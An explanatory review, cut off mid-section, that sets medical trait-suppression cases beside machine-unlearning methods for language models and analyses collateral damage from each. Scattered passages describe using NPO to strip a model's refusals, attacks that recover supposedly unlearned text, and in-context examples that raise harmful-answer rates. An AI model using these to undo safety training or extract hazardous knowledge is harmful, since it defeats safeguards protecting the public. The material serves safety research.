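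Much earlier, Vessey and Doll (1972), in *Thymectomy and Cancer*, followed 382 London patients after thymus surgery for myasthenia gravis. Five died of cancers outside the thymus, compared with 5.5 expected from national death rates. This is reassuring, but with so few expected deaths, the study could have missed a moderate increase in risk.

The reason for removing the thymus can matter more than the removal itself. Tsirkin and colleagues found no deaths among 41 myasthenia patients whose thymus had been removed, while 14 of 101 similar patients who had kept theirs died. Among 65 people who had the operation for other reasons, nine died, and eight of those had a tumor in the thymus. These groups are small, and surgeons may have chosen fitter patients for the operation.

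Bernatz, Prudente and colleagues (2026), in *Thymic health consequences in adults*, studied 27,612 adults who still had a thymus, using an AI system they trained to rate the gland's condition from chest scans. In the larger of their two groups, from a lung cancer screening trial, 13.4% of people whose thymus rated in the best quarter died within 12 years, compared with 25.5% of those in the worst quarter. But many people in the worst quarter were also older or sicker. Adjusting for age, sex, smoking, weight and known diseases shrank the gap in the death rate from 51% to 23%. In the smaller group, from the Framingham Heart Study, the link with overall deaths was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

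Even the adjusted figures may confuse cause and effect. Illness shrinks the thymus, which the doctors who performed those early autopsies didn't realize, so a poor rating could result from undiagnosed disease. The link with cardiovascular disease is another reason for doubt. Bernatz and colleagues found that 7.5% of people with the worst ratings died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 2.9% of those with the best. If a failing thymus caused these deaths, removing the thymus should cause them too. But Kooshesh, Foy and colleagues (2025), in *Adult thymectomy is associated with increased mortality risk from cancer*, found more cancer deaths after removal and no increase in cardiovascular deaths.

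Researchers agree more on practice than on the numbers. Tsirkin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues support removing a diseased thymus when there is a good medical reason, but advise surgeons not to remove a healthy one just for convenience. Shelly and colleagues found no general harm, but they also urge caution about incidental removal. This seems sensible, since a patient gains little from losing a healthy thymus.

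### Pain

Pain from a recent injury prompts people to rest. The pain of osteoarthritis, in which joints wear down over many years, seems much less useful, and ordinary painkillers often don't relieve it well. Nerve growth factor is a protein that makes pain nerves more sensitive in damaged tissue. Drug companies developed antibodies to block it, including tanezumab.

In the first results, which Nancy Lane and colleagues reported in 2010, knee pain during walking fell by 45% to 62% on various doses of tanezumab, compared with 22% on placebo. That same year, US regulators halted most trials of these antibodies because some patients' joints had deteriorated so quickly that the joints had to be replaced. Patients who also took common anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen, seemed to be at particular risk.

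The trials later resumed with lower doses and closer monitoring of the joints. In a study published in 2021, Marc Hochberg and colleagues compared tanezumab with anti-inflammatory painkillers in 2,996 people with osteoarthritis of the hip or knee. Serious joint problems, mostly unusually rapid wear, occurred in 7.1% of patients on the higher dose, 3.8% on the lower dose and 1.5% on the anti-inflammatory painkillers. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 19 to 1 that the proposed safety measures would not make the benefits outweigh the risks, and the manufacturers stopped developing the drug.

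The damage may have occurred partly because patients who no longer felt pain put too much weight on damaged joints. People born without pain ruin their joints in a similar way. But the lower dose of tanezumab caused more joint damage than ordinary painkillers while relieving pain only about as well, which suggests that the loss of pain was not the whole cause. This comparison is close to the test of comparing two methods that suppress a trait equally. Nerve growth factor may help to maintain joints or their nerves in some other way, or the antibody may have blocked a warning that the pain questionnaires did not measure. The trials cannot settle which explanation is right.

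### The tonsils and the appendix

Charles Darwin thought the appendix was a useless remnant, and many doctors saw the tonsils mainly as a source of infection. Removing tonsils became almost routine. In a survey of 1,000 New York schoolchildren in the 1930s, 61% had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the rest and recommended the operation for 45% of them. A second group of doctors then examined the children the first group had cleared and recommended it for nearly half.

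Both organs contain immune tissue, so removing them might have long-term effects. Sean Byars and colleagues used Danish health registers to follow almost 1.2 million children, some of whom had their tonsils or adenoids (similar tissue behind the nose) removed before age nine. They reported in 2018 that people without tonsils later had nearly three times the risk of nose and throat diseases. However, children usually have their tonsils removed because of frequent throat infections or trouble breathing. The researchers adjusted for many earlier illnesses, but registers don't record every sore throat, and a child prone to such problems may remain so after surgery.

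Randomized trials avoid this problem, but they are shorter. In a British trial published in 2023, 453 adults with recurrent tonsillitis had either prompt surgery or ordinary care. Over two years, the surgery group had a median of 23 days with a sore throat, compared with 30 in the other group. The operation helped these patients in the short term, but the trial does not show its effects decades later or in people who had little wrong with their tonsils.

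Studies of appendix removal and Parkinson's disease have even reached opposite results. A Swedish registry study from 2018 found that people without an appendix were 19% less likely to develop the disease. A study of 62 million American patient records, presented the next year, found the disease more than three times as often in people who had had their appendix removed. The same operation cannot have both effects, and differences between the patients probably explain much of the disagreement.

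Roland Andersson and colleagues studied ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel, in over 200,000 Swedes who had had their appendix removed. People who had the operation for appendicitis later had a lower risk of colitis than other people, but those who had it for unexplained stomach pain did not. If losing the appendix were enough to protect against colitis, both groups should have benefited. Appendicitis itself, or whatever makes people prone to it, may explain the lower risk.

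Yet the appendix may still affect colitis once a person has it. A trial published in 2025 followed 197 people whose colitis was under control. The disease returned within a year in 36% of those who had their appendix removed and 56% of those who kept it. So an organ that probably has some immune function can also contribute to a disease.

### Harmful, harmless, or dependent on the patient

Some of the six cases need more than one row, because the outcome depended on how far doctors went or whom they treated.

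| Intervention | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiating infants' thymuses | Harmful | Many more thyroid cancers than among siblings |
| Cooling infected patients below normal temperature | Harmful | Two trials stopped early because of deaths |
| Blocking nerve growth factor in osteoarthritis | Harmful to a minority | More joint damage than with ordinary painkillers |
| Treating fever in hospitalized adults | Harmless on average | Almost equal death rates in 16 trials |
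| Giving young children iron | Depends on the patient | More serious illness on Pemba, but benefits for iron-deficient children whose infections were treated |
| Blocking TNF | Depends on the patient | More deaths in one septic shock trial, relief in arthritis |
| Removing an adult's thymus | Depends on the patient | Useful for some diseases; studies disagree about long-term harm |
| Removing the tonsils or appendix | Depends on the patient | Benefits in trials of selected patients; registry studies are hard to interpret |

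We can't infer much from these verdicts about how often blocking a trait does harm, because well-known cases are a biased sample. Historians rarely study a drug that blocks a bodily response without causing trouble, but a disaster may appear in textbooks for decades. Suppose doctors try 1,000 interventions and 50 of them do serious harm. If 80% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones become well known, people will hear about 40 harmful interventions and 19 harmless ones. They might conclude that about two-thirds of such interventions do serious harm, when the true figure is 5%.

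The harmless cases here are not a fair sample either. Researchers ran large trials of fever treatment because they already suspected fever was useful, but nobody runs such trials for the many minor symptoms that people suppress every day.

The record can also miss slow harms. Doctors easily notice a patient who dies during surgery, but a small increase in cancer ten years later looks like chance unless someone compares thousands of patients. Surgeons had been removing healthy adult thymuses for decades before the Massachusetts study made that comparison on a large scale, and other operations may have slow effects that nobody has looked for.

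## How removal methods change a model and why they hit more than the target

The radiation that shrank children's thymus glands also hit the thyroid, because the two organs lie close together. Training a model to remove one behavior can similarly affect others. Behaviors in a model are close when they use the same parameters or similar activation patterns, and developers can't see this overlap in advance the way a surgeon can see an organ.

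### Six ways to remove a behavior

Developers who want a model to stop flattering its users, for example, could use any of six main methods, which differ in what they change and how they protect everything else.

#### Gradient ascent

The developers collect prompts with flattering answers as the forget set. For each answer, they compute the prediction loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer, and the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Ordinary training makes the answer more likely by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, so gradient ascent moves them along the gradient to make it less likely.

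This loss has no upper limit. Lowering *p* from 1% to 0.01% raises it by as much as lowering *p* from 100% to 1%, so training keeps lowering *p* long after the behavior has become rare. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent on its own soon made a model lose its other abilities and produce gibberish. The method also treats every word of an answer alike. When it is used to unlearn the birth year of a made-up book's author, for example, it also makes ordinary phrases such as "was born in" less likely (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

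To hold the rest of the model in place, developers usually add a retain set and minimize

−(forget loss) + *λ* × (retain loss),

where *λ* sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss can be the ordinary prediction loss on the retained answers. It can also measure how far the model's predictions on those examples have moved from the original model's. In a comparison of six methods by Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, the methods that stayed close to the original model did less damage, although they also differed in other ways.

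#### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses the same forget set but pushes less as the behavior fades. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, but NPO uses only the worse ones. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/*β*) × log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)ᵝ).

Here *p* is again the current model's probability of giving the unwanted answer, and *p*₀ is the original model's. The ratio *p*/*p*₀ starts at 1 and falls during training. The loss can't go below zero, so making an answer rarer can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. The positive number *β* controls how soon the push to lower *p* weakens. Each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by the weight 2(*p*/*p*₀)ᵝ / (1 + (*p*/*p*₀)ᵝ).

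| Probability of the unwanted answer | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO, *β* = 0.1 | Weight in NPO, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth of the original | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| One hundredth of the original | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

As *β* approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting values at a steady rate, while with NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

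NPO has no retain term, so developers often add one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a moderate retain term also improved forgetting. They suggest that the term preserved the general form of the answers, which left NPO to remove the specific facts.

NPO also works on behaviors. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove refusals, with a model's own refusals on one subject as the forget set.

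#### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes what happens inside the model instead of directly penalizing its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it to remove knowledge that could help people make biological weapons or attack computers. The developers pick one layer, draw a random direction *u* and keep it fixed. They then minimize

average of ‖*h*(forget text) − *cu*‖² + *α* × average of ‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖².

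In this formula, *h* is the layer's activations in the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the same layer's activations in the original model. The double bars measure distance. The first term pushes the activations for every forget text toward the same meaningless point, *cu*, where *c* sets the point's distance from the origin. The second term keeps the activations for retain texts where they were, and *α* sets its strength. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

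The later layers then receive activations that carry little information about the text. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that this makes the model less confident about each next word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. That may be acceptable for a question about anthrax, but it is not much of an improvement if the goal is to stop the model from flattering people and it responds with nonsense instead.

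RMU is also rather imprecise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes methods like it for disturbing activations without distinguishing between the concepts in them, even though different kinds of knowledge overlap there.

#### Supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the developers write a better answer to each prompt that produced flattery and train the model to give that answer, so it learns a sensible replacement for the old one. The loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability of the corrected answer. It approaches zero as the model learns, which gives the training a natural end point. Including a retain set of ordinary prompts and answers can preserve other behavior.

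The main difficulty is that a small set of corrections fits many rules. If every corrected answer is "I don't know", the model may learn to give that answer everywhere. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with commonsense questions. The cruder correction for deception that Tang and Khanna tested similarly taught models to ignore their instructions in general.

#### Reinforcement learning against the behavior

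Here developers supply prompts but no answers. The model answers each prompt several times, and a person or another model scores the results. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If a candid answer earns 1, a flattering one earns 0 and the average is 0.5, training weights the two equally but in opposite directions. For the flattering answer, this amounts to gradient ascent on an answer the model has just written. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from the original model's.

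The score can affect only what the model does during training. Once the model rarely flatters in training, few flattering answers remain to penalize, so whatever could still produce flattery in other situations stays largely unchanged. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages models from using unwanted abilities on common inputs but leaves the abilities intact.

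#### Steering

Steering changes no parameters. Developers look for a direction *v* in the activations that represents flattery, for example by subtracting the average activations for candid answers from those for flattering ones. Then, while the model runs, they either subtract a multiple of *v* from its activations or remove the component along *v*. If *v* has length 1, removing the component replaces the activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *h*·*v* is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

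Switching the steering off restores the original model exactly, which makes the method useful for experiments. But steering has no retain set. If developers apply it to every word, it also alters the activations of anything else that uses *v*, even when the model was not about to flatter anyone.

### What one training step does to everything else

Interference arises because an ascent step of size *η* adds *η* times the forget gradient to parameters that other examples also depend on. If the step is small, the loss on any other set of examples changes by about *η* times the inner product of the forget gradient and that set's gradient.

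Take a model with just two parameters, a forget gradient of (3, 1), a retain gradient of (1, −2) and *η* = 0.1. The step changes the parameters by (0.3, 0.1), with these effects:

- The forget loss rises by 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 1.0.
- The retained loss rises by 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) = 0.1.

Raising the first parameter hurts both the target and the retained ability. Raising the second also hurts the target but helps the retained ability, which offsets most of the damage from the first. With a retain gradient of (1, −3), the two effects on the retained ability would cancel, and with (1, −4) the retained loss would fall by 0.1.

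The formula describes one small step. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict whether an effect is harmful and which examples are harmed most, but not the outcome of a whole training run, because the gradients change during training.

They also found that ascent damaged more of a model's other knowledge when the forget set included facts the model had never learned. The gradients for these facts had no specific memory to act on and overlapped broadly with the gradients for everything else. Developers who write imaginary examples of a behavior that their model doesn't have may run into the same problem.

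The damage in the two-parameter example is interference, because a slightly different step avoids it. Changing the parameters by (0.28, 0.14) leaves the retained loss unchanged and raises the forget loss by 0.98, 2% less than the original step did.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when such a step exists. For gradients of a given length, the least possible damage grows with their inner product, and beyond a threshold every small step that achieves the required forgetting also harms the retained examples. In the example, a step no longer than the original one can raise the forget loss by up to about 0.99 without raising the retained loss. If the two gradients were identical, any step that raised the forget loss would raise the retained loss by the same amount.

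Chen and colleagues' threshold covers only one small step from the model's current state. A long series of steps, some of them on retained examples, might still separate two abilities whose gradients are identical at the start. Identical gradients therefore don't prove that the retained ability depends on the target, or that the damage is lost function.

### Why overlap is common

A model has more concepts than neurons, but it can represent each concept as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 4,096 activations can have only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. A proof in *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) implies that a random direction in such a layer has a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero to any given concept at least 98% of the time, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means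 the same direction. A model can therefore represent a great many concepts, though they interfere with one another a little.

The directions for related concepts, however, may overlap much more than random ones. Suppose that flattery has the direction (1, 0) and politeness has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A polite answer that flatters nobody produces the activations (3, 4), which give a politeness signal of 5. If the developers steer the model by erasing the flattery direction, the activations become (0, 4), and the politeness signal falls to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The answer loses over a third of its politeness even though it contained no flattery.

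Training causes the same kind of damage. In a simple linear model, the gradient for an example is proportional to its representation, so unlearning one example changes the prediction for another in proportion to the inner product of their representations. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that gradient ascent in such a model mainly damages retained examples whose representations point in a similar direction to that of the forgotten example. Similarly, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a language model's answers changed most on the retained examples closest to the forget set.

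Behaviors seem to overlap in this way too. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals about cybersecurity, the model also refused fewer requests about public safety, which had a similar internal representation. They removed refusals on only two subjects, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately changed a shared direction. They made the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity with variants of RMU that replaced the random target. One variant pushed the activations for the forget texts toward a direction representing truthfulness, and another erased that direction from them. The forget texts were unrelated to the truthfulness test, but the model's score on it rose from 39.0% to 44.9% with the first variant and fell to 26.1% with the second. Adding or erasing a random direction left the score at about 38.5%. The second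 variant also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by six percentage points, so some of the drop in truthfulness may reflect broader damage.

### A retain set protects only what it samples

A retain set preserves the model's behavior only on the examples in it and on whatever changes along with them. In the two-parameter model, the corrected step of (0.28, 0.14) fully protected the retained ability. But if the model has another ability, with a gradient of (2, 1), that the retain set leaves out, the corrected step raises that ability's loss by 0.7, as much as the original step would have.

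Peleg and colleagues made a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. The retain set covered related subjects, such as other accidents and space missions, but the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. They then asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning, five of the six methods produced wrong answers or gibberish, and one model replied that the word has no double L. The models were trained to fail on the forget set and succeed on the retain set, and failing whenever "Challenger" appears satisfies both goals. After RMU, the model failed on every capitalized "Challenger" but not on lowercase "challenger".

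A broader retain set helped most methods, but not NPO. Peleg and colleagues added other uses of the word, questions about the space shuttle itself, and questions with the same form as the forgotten ones. With gradient ascent plus a retain term, the average score on knowledge the model should have kept rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning.

The examples closest to the target need protection most, but training on them is also the most likely to restore the target. RMU used general Wikipedia articles as its retain set because the biology and computing texts originally collected for that purpose risked bringing back the knowledge it was meant to remove. The model then lost introductory virology along with the dangerous material.

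Choosing a retain set is even harder when the target is a behavior. Someone can write out the facts about space shuttles, though the list is long. To protect everything that flattery might be tied to, developers would have to guess that the retain set should include politeness, encouragement, agreement with users who are right, and perhaps a dozen other things, and it would cover any hidden function only by luck.

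### Suppression and removal

A model's output can change without the model losing what produced it. Ren and colleagues argue that even gradient ascent, which was designed to reverse training, mostly suppresses what the model learned. In one experiment they describe, the activations for questions the model was trained to forget moved into their own cluster, while those for retained and never-seen questions stayed together. If the model had forgotten the first group, its activations should have resembled those for never-seen questions, but the model seemed to recognize these questions and respond by failing. Adding one of them to a normal question in the same prompt often made the model fail at the normal question too.

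Evidence on whether RMU removes knowledge is mixed. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could hardly recover the hazardous knowledge, but such classifiers may miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form. When Peleg and colleagues tested RMU, they recovered only 4% of the facts about the Challenger disaster with direct questions, but 80% when they also asked indirect questions, for example about "the disaster of January 1986".

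Lee and colleagues showed that even perfect outputs would not prove that a model had lost a capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost the same predictions on both languages. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so it must have kept something useful for Korean. A new network with random parameters, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

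Recovering text from a model can also overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning. Ren and colleagues describe an attack that feeds a model specially optimized numbers in place of words, and it can extract even text that the model never learned.

Because the difference between suppression and removal matters for some purposes, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the term "unlearning" for deleting the influence of specified training examples. Success would then mean matching a model retrained without those examples. Most unwanted behaviors have no such standard. Flattery, for example, may come from millions of documents and from the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, so no one can say exactly which examples to leave out. If a model loses some other ability when flattery is removed, developers therefore can't check whether a model trained without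 flattery would have lacked that ability too.

Suppression leaves more of the behavior's internal basis in place, so it should do less damage to other functions that depend on that basis, such as the refusal check in the made-up model. But the behavior may return when someone fine-tunes the model, even on unrelated data, or finds a prompt that the training did not cover. This risk is greater for a model with downloadable weights, which anyone can retrain, than for one kept on its developer's servers.

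## Knowledge lost around an unlearned subject

Knowledge is easier to study than behavior because researchers can write questions about the forgotten subject, related subjects, and unrelated ones. The answers show how far the damage spreads and can suggest whether the lost knowledge depended on what the developers removed.

### Damage fades with distance

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subject areas and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three methods. These were gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its own predictions with the scores for unwanted words lowered. They then tested every unlearned model on its forget set, other passages from the same area, and passages from the other areas.

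Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *n* words of a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Su and colleagues divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 5 means the probability of a correct word typically fell to a fifth of what it had been.

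For gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages to check whether the model had lost facts.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Drop in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 points |
| Same subject area | 3.80 | 3.6 points |
| Other areas | 2.42 | 2.9 points |

The two measures give different estimates of how much of the damage reached distant subjects. Su and colleagues compared forget sets using a damage ratio, the logarithm of the perplexity ratio on the tested passages divided by the logarithm of the perplexity ratio on the forget set. With the averages in the table, the damage ratio for distant subjects is log 2.42 / log 5.20, or 0.54, so by this measure they were damaged over half as much as the target. But the drop in correct answers was less than a third as large for distant subjects as for the target. Perplexity also rises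 when a model loses only the style or wording of a text, so it probably overstates the loss of facts.

The 2.9-point drop on passages about distant subjects is almost certainly interference, because those passages share few facts with the forget set. The same general damage could account for most of the 3.6-point drop within the subject area. The remaining difference of about 0.7 points could reflect the loss of knowledge that depended on the forgotten passages, but it is small enough that it could also be chance.

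NPO and UNDIAL were much milder than gradient ascent. They raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65, while gradient ascent raised it by a factor of 12.85 on Qwen. Gradient ascent had no retain term in these experiments, which helps explain its stronger effect. NPO and UNDIAL were not necessarily more precise, since they also affected the target less. With all three methods and both models, the average damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on distant subjects.

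### Predicting the damage beforehand

Some forget sets did much more damage than others under identical settings. Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage ratio before any unlearning, using 80 measurements of the texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary, and similarity in meaning. They fitted three standard statistical models to nine subject areas. They tested these models first by leaving out each of the nine areas in turn, then on a tenth area they had kept aside.

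For each combination of language model and unlearning method, the best of the three predictors explained 53% to 87% of the variation in the areas left out in turn, and 58% to 89% in the tenth area. These figures somewhat overstate how well developers could predict the damage, because the best predictor varied and they would have to choose one without knowing which would work best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the predictor that did best on the areas left out in turn explained 87% of the variation there but only 50% in the tenth. A simpler predictor explained 79% and 75%.

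The most informative measurement was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the tested passages. The closer they were, the greater the damage. Forget sets with longer passages, or with passages that closely resembled one another, also tended to do more harm. On Llama, the distance alone ranked the damage from UNDIAL about as well as all 80 measurements did, but it was less accurate for the other two methods. It is unclear how good the rankings were overall. The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama in one place and at least 0.86 in another, apparently for the same test. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking.)

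Developers can use the predictions to decide where to look for damage, but not to determine why it occurs, because subjects closer to the target are more likely both to share parameters with it and to rely on the same facts.

### Knowledge holes

Unlearning can cause severe damage that has little effect on standard test scores. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested RMU on Zephyr 7B with a forget set of biology texts, and three other methods on Mistral 7B with 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons.

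Researchers searched for holes in the unlearned model's knowledge in two ways. First, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If a text explained how to mix a bomb, for example, the question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions, on any subject, that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning an incomplete answer or gibberish.

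| Unlearning method | Keyword questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | General knowledge test (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

Before unlearning, none of the keyword questions and at most 1% of the searched ones scored 1. Ko and colleagues kept only searched questions that had already produced the worst possible score, so the often-quoted 98.7% doesn't estimate how often the model fails. The keyword questions are a fairer sample, and their failure rates are still high. The general knowledge test detected almost none of this, perhaps partly because a model can pick the right multiple-choice option even when it can no longer write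 a coherent answer.

Many of the failures look like interference. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one model repeated the word "here". Another began a sentence about catching a butterfly and then produced a string of numbers and letters. The models had partly lost the ability to write sensible text in certain contexts, and neither answer suggests that the model lacked a fact about drugs or weapons.

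The timing of the damage also suggests interference. After 600 training steps with the first method in the table, 4% of answers to the forget set were still harmful, and the average score on the keyword questions had fallen from 7.3 to 7.0. By step 740, no harmful answers remained, but the average had fallen to 3.4. Removing the last few harmful answers had done nearly all the measured damage to neighboring knowledge. The search still found many holes at step 600, so stopping earlier would not have prevented all of them.

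Ko and colleagues could not easily repair the holes. When they retrained the unlearned model on the questions it had failed, the keyword questions recovered, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases. When they trained it to match the original model's predictions on those questions, harmful answers returned in 90%. The retraining could have reversed the whole edit, so this is not clear evidence that the harmless answers relied on the harmful knowledge. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the share of keyword questions scoring 1 was 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, and the search found new holes each time.

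*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that knowledge holes also occur in models that process both text and images.

### Dual-use subjects

Separating harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge is hardest in dual-use subjects, where the same expertise has both harmful and harmless uses. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned biological weapons and is then asked whether Botox is suitable for treating migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon, so it isn't obvious whether the model should still be able to answer.

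Hu and colleagues built a set of tests in which forgotten and retained material appear together. In one, they replaced wrong answers in general knowledge questions with terms from the forgotten texts, so an algebra question might include a viral protein as an option. The correct answer stayed the same, but accuracy after RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Gradient ascent and NPO models did about as well as before. Algebra doesn't depend on virology, so the drop after RMU is interference.

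In another test, they put a forgotten question and a retained one in the same prompt. The unlearned models' answers then usually contained less than half as much of the original answer to the retained question as when the models were asked it alone. Some of this drop may not come from unlearning, because answering two questions at once leaves less room for each, and the comparison doesn't include the original model's score on the paired questions.

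#### Harmful and benign uses of the same concept

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, paired 2,583 harmful answers with benign answers about the same concept, such as cybersecurity or disinformation. They trained models on both and then unlearned the harmful half, with the benign half as the retain set. For comparison, they trained another copy of the original model on the benign answers alone. A judge model rated answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to benign questions for usefulness, both from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

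| Training | Harmfulness | Usefulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The model that never trained on the harmful answers was the most useful, so the benign skills did not depend on those answers. In principle, the other models could have kept most of the usefulness they lost. But this comparison can't show whether the benign skills depended on knowledge from pretraining, because every model started with whatever Llama had already learned about hacking or fraud. Kale and Harris also left out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

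Another of their findings also suggests interference. The difference between usefulness and harmfulness varied widely among concepts, and the pattern changed from model to model. For example, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama. If the overlap lay entirely in the subject matter, the same concepts should have been hard to separate in both models, so the way each model represents a concept probably matters too.

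#### Orthogonal boundary unlearning

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect benign knowledge by restricting how unlearning can change the model. Earlier methods, including CIR, also keep changes away from certain directions, but they protect those used by other texts, while Ronchetti protects those used by benign questions that closely resemble the hazardous ones.

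The method runs the benign questions through the model and records the activations *h* that enter a layer. It then finds the main directions in these activations, enough to account for 95% of their average squared length, and makes them the columns of a matrix *V*. The matrix

*P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ

removes those directions from any activation. (*I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.) Where ordinary unlearning would change the layer's weights by Δ*W*, this method changes them by Δ*W P*. If a benign activation lies entirely in the protected directions, then *Ph* = 0, and the layer's output for it stays exactly the same.

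Suppose that, in two dimensions, benign questions produce activations along (0.6, 0.8) and a hazardous question produces the activation (1, 0). Removing the part along the protected benign direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), with length 0.8, so unlearning can still act on most of the hazardous activation. But if the hazardous question also produced (0.6, 0.8), nothing would be left to act on. At that layer, no change to the weights could affect one question without affecting the other.

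Ronchetti tested four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the layers he changed, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which left plenty of room for unlearning. On Qwen3.5-4B, he also ran the same unlearning without the protection:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmful requests answered | The same, after one benign example in the prompt | Loss on benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|
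| Original model | 17.9% | 37.4% | – |
| Unlearned without protection | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Unlearned with protection | 1.5% | 15.8% | 0.0 points |

The loss on benign neighboring questions was zero both with and without the remedy, so the experiment had no damage to repair. The test also measured only whether the model answered benign questions instead of refusing, not whether its answers were right. A model that had forgotten how to fix a security flaw could still get a perfect score by answering confidently.

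This test may have missed some damage. Ronchetti thinks the unprotected model resisted harmful requests after a benign example because unlearning had disrupted its processing of the example. If he is right, the model had lost some benign ability, even though its benign score did not change.

The method lowered Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The accuracy of IBM's Granite model fell much further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. In Ronchetti's tests, every large drop in hazardous knowledge came with a large drop in general knowledge. The protected directions came from benign material similar to the hazardous questions, so other knowledge was unprotected, much like knowledge left out of a retain set.

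### Whether dangerous and benign knowledge can be separated

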